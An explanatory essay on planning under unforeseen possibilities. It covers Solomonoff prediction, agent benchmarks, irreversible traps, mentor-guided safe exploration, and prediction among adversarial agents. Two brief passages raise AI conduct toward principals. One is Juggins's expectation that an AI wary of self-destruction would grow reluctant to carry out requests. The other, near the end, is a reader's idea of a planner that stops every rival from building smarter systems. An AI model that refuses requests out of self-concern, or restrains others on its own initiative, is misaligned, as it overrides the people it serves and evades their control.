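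That example is consistent with a weaker rule, since the old ratio still holds assuming there is no party. The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a counterexample to the weaker rule too. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads and lion each have a probability of 0.5. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.05, all of it should come from the lion's share, leaving heads at 0.5 and lion at 0.45. Keeping the old ratio would put both at 0.475, giving a fair coin a less than even chance of landing heads.

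A defender of the rule could say that each example involves two steps, a discovery that keeps the ratios and then ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens after the discovery to prompt the learning. They conclude that no general rule of this kind exists, and that the ratio between two possibilities stays the same only when the discovery has no bearing on which is more likely.

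They do defend a rule for planners who expect to make discoveries. If a planner expects only its awareness to grow, its present probabilities should equal the average of the ones it expects to have later. A courier who thinks that next month's probability for unlisted delays is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent should use 3 per cent today. The rule keeps a planner consistent with its expectations, but those expectations may be badly wrong.

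### Solomonoff's answer: a list that leaves nothing out

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that avoids unawareness by starting with every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Suppose it watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(x) to every possible sequence x, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The predictor uses the weighted sum

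ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. If the true environment μ is computable, it is somewhere on the list, and a short argument limits how wrong the predictor can be. Write K for K(μ):

1. The sum includes the true environment's own term, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x) for every sequence.
2. The logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore never more than K ln 2. Its expected value is the sum, over all predictions, of a measure of error called relative entropy.
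3. If the true probability that the next symbol is 1 is p and the predictor says q, the relative entropy of that prediction is at least 2(p − q)².
4. The expected total of (p − q)² over all predictions, however many there are, is therefore at most (ln 2 / 2)·K, or about 0.347K.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit as K ln 2 plus a constant, which is about twice as large because the treatise counts the error for both symbols.

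For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 counts 0.25 towards this limit, so the predictor can be that wrong at most 1,386 times on average, even in an endless sequence. If the environment involves no chance, the predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts their number on the order of K. Where chance makes some wrong guesses unavoidable, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of extra wrong guesses grows only as the square root of the number of unavoidable ones, so four times as many unavoidable wrong guesses lead to about twice as many extra ones.

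Unforeseen possibilities need not defeat every reasoner. Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable pattern some probability from the start, so a possibility that another planner might leave out, such as a closed bridge, begins with a low probability that evidence can raise.

One condition of the reply is unlimited computation. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* describes the scheme as uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly. The paper also extends the scheme to smaller classes of environments, some of which a computer can handle, but the planner then again misses anything outside the chosen class.

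Approximating the full scheme is also risky. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to Solomonoff's on average over all hypotheses and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with K. An environment with K = 100 has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an approximation can repeatedly make wrong predictions there with almost no effect on the average. If the average gap is one millionth, the total error in such an environment could be on the order of 10²⁴ (leaving constants aside), compared with at most 35 for the exact predictor. This is a worst case, and good approximations may do far better in the environments people care about, but closeness on average does not guarantee that they will.

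The other condition is that the list includes the true environment. The laws of physics may well be computable, but the condition can still fail if an opponent works out the predictor's forecast and does the opposite.

Even when both conditions hold, the limit does not determine when the errors occur. An environment might follow one rule for a billion steps and then switch to another. Specifying when it switches takes about 30 bits, which adds only about 10 to the limit. The predictor could therefore make a billion excellent predictions and then, without warning, a run of bad ones.

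The limit also doesn't account for how serious each error is. A confident but wrong forecast adds 1 to the total, whether it concerns a parcel or a collapsing bridge. The theorem applies to a predictor that only observes, whereas a planner may have to take expensive or harmful actions to get the evidence it needs.

The limit grows with the length of the environment's description. If describing a city's traffic took one megabyte, or 8 million bits, the limit would be about 2.8 million. That is negligible over an endless future, but it may exceed the number of predictions a courier makes in a lifetime.

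### Agents whose environment changes

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents cope when an assumption behind their usual method stops being true. The agents carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers examined successful runs to find the conditions each one relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. They then changed one of those conditions without telling the agent. They kept the instructions and the test of success the same, and used only changes that an agent could overcome.

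Across seven language models, the changes cut the average success rate from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on one set of tasks, and from 63.6 to 37.6 and from 56.2 to 39.8 on two others. A model's success rate on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well it coped with the changes. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 94.5 to 61.9 per cent, while Kimi-2.6's fell only from 92.7 to 74.7.

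Telling the agents in advance what had changed recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, so most of the difficulty was in working out what had happened. Noticing that something had changed was often easy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both did so in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker agents tended to repeat the command that had just failed.

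Longer reasoning helped some models. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, but Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount. Qwen3-8B, a small model, succeeded on 11.1 per cent of the changed tasks after ordinary training and on 29.5 per cent after training that included other changed tasks. Agents can therefore learn, to some extent, to cope with surprises they cannot foresee.

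Singh and colleagues call this a bounded form of adaptation. Each task had one change, which always had a workaround and usually became apparent when a command failed. Stronger models had also appeared by late 2026.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the rules change in the middle of a task. An agent sees a series of cases, for instance in healthcare or cybersecurity, and picks one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which response is best. The agent can test the rule any number of times on cases of its own design. At some point, without warning, one factor in the rule is replaced with a different one, and the effect of another is reversed.

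Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest of eight models, with 67.3 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points. Letting agents keep a record of past cases, so that they depended less on their own tests, raised it by 9.4. Running more tests did not guarantee a better score, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 113 tests and scored 52.9, while Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 88. The higher-scoring models were better at identifying what had changed.

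Wang and colleagues told the agents which four families of rules might apply, and the rule stayed within its family when it changed. The agents were therefore uncertain about which listed possibility was true, but they never had to think of one that was missing from the list.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives agents much less to start with. It consists of 135 small video games that its designers made to be unlike existing games and unlike one another. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level is

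(human actions / agent's actions)²,

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a good human player scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The overall score gives later levels more weight, and at least two people with no special training had to finish each game before the designers accepted it.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. The designers stopped an agent after about five times as many actions as a human usually takes. Even a level finished at that limit would score about 4 per cent, so the models finished very few levels.

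The scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent in September, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reported 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. If a model finished every level with equal efficiency, 79 per cent would mean using about one-eighth more actions than a good human player. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent, but only with a special test setup.

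Scores can depend heavily on the setup. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a program of strategies that researchers had written after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored zero with or without the program. The September setup also let a model choose which notes to carry forward, so scores from different months may not be exactly comparable. Even so, a rise from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can handle only situations whose rules they have already learned.

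The designers say that the games require an agent to deal with "unknown unknowns". This is true of the rules and goals, but the player knows the form of everything that can happen, because the screen is always a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A short program could list all 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible screens. This is close to Solomonoff's setting, in which the symbols are known and only the program that produces them is unknown.

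The games are easier in other ways. Nothing changes while the player thinks, some games have an undo button, and the first level is an easy introduction. The player can also be sure that a solution exists and that a person could find it in about 20 minutes. The courier, by contrast, has to plan while traffic moves, may see no sign on the road of the council's decision to close the bridge until it is too late, and may have no way to deliver the parcel on time.

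Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that an agent can work out unfamiliar rules by experiment when everything relevant appears in front of it and mistakes do little harm. It is much weaker evidence of whether an agent would think to look for something that has not appeared.

Ordinary work is closer to an open environment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from possibilities the models failed to consider, because a model can fall short for many other reasons, such as weak judgement about what a reader needs.

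## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo button, but many real tasks contain traps, meaning states from which an agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Contingency plans and fast reactions help only if the agent can still do something useful after a failure. A courier who finds a bridge closed can take a detour, but if the van rolls into the river with the only copy of a manuscript, the courier cannot deliver it, however quickly they react.

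AI agents that operate software can already take actions that cannot be undone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting a record, sending a message and committing a financial transaction as examples. It adds that an early irreversible step can also limit which corrections are possible later.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on tasks where some mistakes cannot be undone. In one example, the direct path to a goal takes 10 units of time but crosses thin ice. Half the time, the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at 50 units. The direct path takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 units on average, so a detour that takes 20 is better.

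One study compared planners on four simulated tasks that were easy apart from a hazard. A planner that predicted one future for each plan, and judged the plan by how close it ended to the goal, succeeded 55.4 per cent of the time. One that sampled eight possible futures and estimated the average time to reach the goal succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time. Letting plans branch on later observations added only 1 to 4 percentage points, because the falls came without warning. Branching helped much more in a task where a switch showed which of two doors was locked, raising success from 59 to 87 per cent with a perfect simulator.

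### Regret and the two doors

*Regret* measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Over T steps, it is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment, minus the agent's expected total. Suppose one of two roads is always ten minutes faster, and a courier tries each for five days before settling on the faster one. The regret is 50 minutes, whether the courier keeps the job for a month or ten years. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to T.

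Suppose an agent must go through one of two identical doors and cannot come back. One door leads to a reward of 1 on every step afterwards and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T when the left door is the good one and pT when the right door is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no learner can guarantee low regret in both cases. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which door is better.

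*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Heaven or Hell" problem for a choice between doors that the agent cannot come back through. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses "Heaven" and "Hell" for states that give the highest and lowest possible reward forever. If the agent could come back, it would lose only a few steps by choosing wrongly.

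Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), for example, assumes that if an agent starts with the worst policy and later switches to the best one, the gap between it and an agent that used the best policy throughout shrinks over time. Other work resets the agent after each attempt, or compares it only with the best policy from its current situation. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent behind the bad door is doing perfectly by that last standard, because nothing it could do there would be better. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, warns that algorithms designed to learn a wide range of environments under such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter.

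### Ruin without error

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. An untried action gives 2 per step for ever with probability 0.9 and 0 for ever with probability 0.1, and an agent that tries it cannot go back. The untried action gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 per step on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward should try it, even though about one in ten such agents will get no reward from then on.

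An irreversible choice that turns out badly is bad luck rather than an error, unless the agent skipped an easy test that could have revealed the outcome. Its regret is still 1 per step forever, so high regret does not prove that the agent reasoned badly.

The choice depends on how bad ruin is. If ruin gave a reward of −8 per step instead of 0, the two actions would be equally good on average. If the reward were any lower, the agent should keep to the known action.

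An agent that takes ten independent risks, each with a one-in-ten chance of irreversible failure, will fail at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Whether it should take them depends on how far the damage spreads. Suppose the agent runs ten machines that each earn 1 per step, and can try a new setting on each that doubles its income with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops it permanently. If a failure stops only one machine, trying all ten settings raises the expected total income from 10 to 18 per step. If any failure stops every machine, trying them all lowers it to 0.9¹⁰ × 20 ≈ 7. Even a single trial would then lower it to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, because it would put the income from the other nine machines at risk, so the agent does better to leave all the settings unchanged.

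Maximising expected reward can make ruin almost certain. Suppose a gamble has a 90 per cent chance of doubling an agent's income and a 10 per cent chance of ending it permanently. One gamble multiplies expected income by 1.8, and ten multiply it by about 357, though the agent has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. After fifty gambles, the chance of survival is about 0.5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who finds this result unacceptable has to change the objective, for instance by giving less weight to enormous incomes or by limiting the total chance of ruin.

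### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) recounts that one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent determined never to miss out in this way will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

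The theorem concerns *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. This requirement is weaker than low regret, since an agent stuck in a trap can still meet it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one such agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

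Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. They proved that any event the agent might cause will then, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. The argument has four steps:

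1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting the chance to try it again.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries that course once more, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart. If it never tries again, it falls short of the best possible result in the second one, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
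4. The agent must therefore try everything again and again. If one course of action has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most about 0.005 per cent.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because they expect an advanced agent would have to lose many other abilities too. But an agent that had made itself indestructible would also satisfy the theorem, and they acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that don't amount to real incapacity. The theorem also gives no time limit, so destruction could be very far off.

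A capable agent doesn't have to explore this much. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 or test an action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give that reward is about 1 in 103. The agent expects to lose more reward than it gains by testing again, so it stops. It may miss a better reward for ever, but accepting that may be sensible if it helps the agent survive in a dangerous world.

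Cohen and colleagues list several approaches to safer exploration, such as penalising risk, practising in simulation, and taking only actions that the agent can probably reverse. Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops needing help.

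Mentee, an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. It can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. Only its exploration is safe, and that depends on the mentor being safe.

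### Juggins's argument that mistakes are inevitable

Juggins's 2025 argument about superintelligent AI starts from how agents acquire skills:

1. An agent becomes skilled by acting, and knowing facts is not enough.
2. An agent acting at the edge of its skill sometimes fails.
3. There is always a harder task, so greater ability moves the edge without removing it.
4. An agent cannot judge its own skill perfectly, so it will sometimes attempt more than it can do.
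5. Therefore, even a superintelligent AI will make mistakes.

Juggins considers such an AI more dangerous because it might kill people by accident while attempting very advanced physics. The claim about self-assessment is consistent with the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in current agents.

An agent doesn't have to attempt a harder task just because one exists. An AI could reach many goals using skills it already has, though an open environment may sometimes force it to do something new. The conclusion is also compatible with mistakes becoming very rare, since it doesn't specify how common or serious they will be. Most failures at the edge of a skill are harmless. A child who falls off a bicycle can get back on, and learns from the fall. Cohen and colleagues describe parents as keeping the world safe enough for this kind of learning, in which a broken arm is acceptable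 but a broken neck is not.

### Learning about traps without entering them

An agent can sometimes learn about a trap from what others know. If one of two doors leads to ruin, a sign that points to the good door 99 times in 100 cuts the risk of ruin from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Kosoy argues that some prior knowledge is essential, and that people already have it for any task they can do, although passing it on to a machine may be difficult.

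Juggins replied to one reader that most theoretical knowledge comes from people trying things and writing down what happened, so it won't help with something radically new. The planner that learned to avoid thin ice supports his claim about where knowledge comes from, because it trained on recorded episodes in which agents had fallen through. But the reader suspected that existing data already contain the answers to many things nobody has tried. For example, an engineer can use the measured strength of steel to calculate that a new design of bridge will stand. People measured that strength by breaking steel samples, so no bridge had to collapse. Prior knowledge helps less when a new system depends on an effect that nobody has measured.

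Simulation lets an agent fail without consequences. If an agent completes 1,000 independent simulated runs without falling into a trap, it can be fairly confident that its chance of falling into one is below 0.3 per cent per simulated run. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that the simulation leaves out a real trap, a million more runs will not reduce that chance. The designers may have left out a detail they thought unimportant or a possibility they did not know about.

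Small trials test an action in the real world while putting less at risk. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 identical machines that each earn 1 per step. A new setting will either double the income of every machine that uses it, with probability 0.9, or permanently stop every machine that uses it, with probability 0.1. Changing all the machines at once earns 1,800 per step on average but risks losing them all. If the agent tries one machine first and the result appears quickly, it can expect 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 999 ≈ 1,900 per step, and it loses at most one machine.

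A small trial helps only if it reveals what a large one would do, and ice that holds a dog may not hold a horse. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that can either act or abstain in each situation. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and may do unlimited harm. They assume that the result of acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar, so the agent can explore safely by staying near what it knows. Their cautious algorithm uses this to reduce its average regret towards zero when situations are drawn from a fixed distribution.

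Caution fails if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations in which the reward for acting is either always 1 or always −99, and it can only find out which by acting. Acting at all loses at least 99 in the bad case, while never acting misses 100 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, every strategy has an average regret of at least 49.5. Liaw and Plaut proved that regret grows at least in proportion to the number of situations if the situations become less familiar as their number grows.

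Advice can help an agent in unfamiliar situations. In the method of Plaut and colleagues, an agent considering an action looks for a similar past situation in which its mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor what to do. They proved that even when some mistakes are irreversible, the agent's average regret, measured against the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives conditions under which the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero, which is a stronger guarantee than a falling average.

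The number of questions can still be very large. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if it takes ten. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which current AI systems cannot do reliably.

The value of advice also depends on the adviser. Kosoy's version assumes an adviser who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. For a task beyond anything people have done, there may be no such adviser. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if asked.

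An agent without good advice might prefer to do nothing. Juggins expects an AI that knows it could destroy itself to become reluctant to carry out some requests. But Liaw and Plaut's guarantee depends on abstaining always being safe, and often it isn't. A surgeon cannot safely stop halfway through an operation, and a driver stalled on a level crossing cannot safely wait for more information about the approaching train.

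## Other agents that predict and adapt

Another agent may change its plans because of what it thinks you have predicted, so a correct prediction can become wrong as soon as that agent works it out. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because a forecast of rain doesn't make rain any more or less likely.

### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a scene from the Sherlock Holmes stories. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) quotes his account in English. Holmes is fleeing his enemy Moriarty on a train from London to Dover. He expects Moriarty to follow in a faster train, so he gets off at the only stop on the way, and Moriarty rushes past. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped there too, but Holmes could have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern suggested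 that so much thinking might leave them both unable to act, or that the less intelligent man might as well surrender in London.

Thinking further ahead doesn't reliably win, however. If Holmes doesn't think about Moriarty and stays on to Dover, a Moriarty who thinks one step ahead goes to Dover and catches him. A Moriarty who thinks three steps ahead expects Holmes to dodge, stops early and misses him. Moriarty needs to know how many steps ahead Holmes will think, and he can't learn this just by being able to think further ahead himself.

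### A guarantee without a prediction

Morgenstern and John von Neumann returned to the scene in their 1944 book on game theory, and solved it by letting each man choose at random. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs they gave Moriarty:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

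Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes, 0 if Holmes slips away at Canterbury but is still in England, and −50 if Holmes escapes from Dover to the Continent. Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains.

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability p, Moriarty's average payoff is

- 100p if he goes to Dover;
- −50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 150p if he stops at Canterbury.

Moriarty may guess p and pick the better option, so Holmes should choose p to make the larger of these two figures as small as possible. One figure rises with p and the other falls, so the larger is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.4. Moriarty then averages 40 whichever option he picks.

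If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q, he averages 150q − 50 when Holmes goes there and 100 − 100q when Holmes gets off early. These are equal at q = 0.6, and the average is again 40. When both men play this way, Moriarty catches Holmes with probability

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Holmes reaches the Continent 16 per cent of the time and slips away at Canterbury the other 36 per cent.

Game theorists call a rule that sets the probability of each action a *mixed strategy*. Holmes can use one without predicting Moriarty's move. Even if Holmes announced that he would go to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty could not average more than 40, however intelligent he was. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game between two players with opposed interests and a finite number of options has a value like this, which each player can secure on average.

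The guarantee covers only the average payoff. A Moriarty who always stops at Canterbury catches this Holmes 60 per cent of the time, but his average payoff is still 40 because Holmes reaches the Continent the rest of the time. The guarantee doesn't make Holmes's position good, and it fails if the table leaves out an option, such as sending an accomplice to the other station.

The probabilities also have to be right. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* calculates that if both men toss a fair coin, Holmes dies half the time, slightly more often than with the best strategies. The bigger problem is that if Moriarty knows Holmes is tossing a coin, he can exploit this by going to Dover every time, for an average payoff of 50.

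Prediction is still useful against an opponent with habits. If Moriarty goes to Dover eight times in ten, Holmes can cut Moriarty's average payoff from 40 to 20 by always getting off at Canterbury. But this makes Holmes predictable too, and Moriarty may have faked the habit.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Morgenstern concluded that economists could not forecast the economy, because people would act on any forecast they trusted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a similar example from traffic. When a service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

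In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose that when a service predicts that a share x of drivers will take route A, the share who do is 0.8 − 0.6x. If it predicts 20 per cent, 68 per cent take the route, but if it predicts 50 per cent, the forecast comes true. They proved that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal.

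If the reaction is not continuous, there may be no such forecast. For example, if every driver takes route A when the forecast share of drivers taking it is below 50 per cent, and avoids it otherwise, every forecast is wrong. Moriarty's reaction is also discontinuous, because he switches from Canterbury to Dover as soon as he thinks the chance of finding Holmes at Dover is above 40 per cent. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think social reactions are so seldom continuous that the theorem rarely applies.

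*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster's probabilities can match the actual frequencies even when its average error is as large as possible. For example, people might trust a forecaster so much that the chance of an event always equals the probability it announces. If the forecaster always says 50 per cent, the event happens half the time, as predicted, but nobody can tell in advance when. If it said 0 or 100 per cent instead, it would be right every time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, which means changing the world so that predictions are more accurate, and distinguish it from *learning*, which means predicting the world better as it is.

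### Sequences that defeat a predictor

An opponent that can run a copy of a predictor can make it wrong every time. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, sets out the method for a program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s:

1. Ask the predictor for the first symbol, and write down the other one.
2. Show the predictor the sequence so far, ask for the next symbol, and again write down the other one.
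3. Repeat step 2 forever.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting a different symbol from the one it predicts. This is called a *diagonal argument*. Solomonoff's predictor is an exception only because no computer can run it. The sequence may still be easy for another predictor. For example, if a program predicts 0 first and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which simply alternates.

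Randomness helps the predictor as it helped Holmes. A predictor that guesses by tossing a fair coin is right half the time on average, whatever the opponent writes. No method of guessing can guarantee a better result, because the opponent can always choose the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess.

Legg used the diagonal argument to prove that powerful predictors cannot be simple. The *complexity* of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, so that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one. The diagonal argument produces a sequence that the predictor cannot learn, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But a program can generate the sequence using only the predictor and c bits of extra instructions, so the predictor's complexity must be more than n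 − c. Legg also showed that a predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than n. For sequences with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough.

The theorem applies to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A program that always predicts 0 can learn some enormously complex sequences if they eventually become all 0s. Similarly, a planner may predict a very complicated agent with a simple model if the agent behaves regularly, but no simple model will work for all agents of that complexity. Similar results hold for time and memory, because an opponent that has computed a prediction needs almost no more of either to reverse it.

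### When each agent tries to predict the other

An opponent can use the diagonal method, which means working out the prediction and then doing something else, only if it can finish running the predictor before it has to act. The philosopher Michael Scriven used the example of a person who does this to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. In the 1960s, David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that he had tacitly assumed both sides could do enough calculation to finish.

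Suppose a predictor and an avoider each try to work out what the other will do, and each needs an hour more computing time than the other has. If the predictor has ten hours and the avoider has five, only the predictor finishes, and its prediction is correct. If the figures are reversed, only the avoider finishes, and it evades the prediction. If both have ten hours, neither finishes and the predictor can only guess. The diagonal argument therefore gives a weak agent little protection against a much stronger predictor.

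In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved that no *inference device* can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about the universe it is part of. An inference device is anything that someone can set up to answer these questions, such as a scientist with a computer. It must be wrong, for instance, if the question is whether its own answer will be no. This limit doesn't depend on computing power, chaos or the laws of physics.

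Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other reliably if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob correctly says yes, Alice has also said yes, which is wrong because Bob did not answer no. If Bob correctly says no, Alice has also said no, which is wrong because Bob did answer no.

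These limits still allow one agent to predict all the others. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert points out that at most one of any number of such devices can do this, and that none of the others can infer it in return. The theorems also concern guaranteed correctness, but a device wrong only about its own answers would be good enough for most purposes. Wolpert accepts that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions.

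Agents that meet repeatedly may learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update by Bayes's rule will learn this if each initially gives some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other's. A list of possible strategies can easily leave out the best replies to the strategies on it.

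Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a list that contains every computable strategy and the best replies. Players who use it in a repeated game end up close to an equilibrium, in which none of them could gain much by changing strategy. In a game like Holmes's, they learn each other's probabilities but cannot predict individual moves. The construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult it. All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify, except perhaps for agents that cooperate or share a culture.

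### Predicting a smarter successor

One reader who replied to Juggins said that simulating a smarter system would amount to building it. This is true of a complete simulation, because it would make the same decisions as the real system and so have the same abilities, even if its designer kept it isolated.

However, the designer may not need to predict every decision. It might be able to prove that the successor will never take certain actions. It might also be confident that the successor will reach its goals, even if the designer doesn't know how, just as people expect Stockfish to win without knowing its moves. But that confidence is reassuring only if the designer knows what the goals are.

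The reader's solution was to prevent anyone from building a smarter system until the planner had worked out how to build one safely. If the universe lasts a trillion years, a delay of a thousand years takes only a billionth of that time. But the planner has to stop every rival from building one first, so it still has to predict or restrain other agents.

### Markets that adapt

In 1935, Morgenstern wrote that perfect foresight in an economy would require each person to know how everyone's actions affect prices and everyone else's behaviour. He said that only "demigods who are exactly alike" could manage it (translated in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, 2025).

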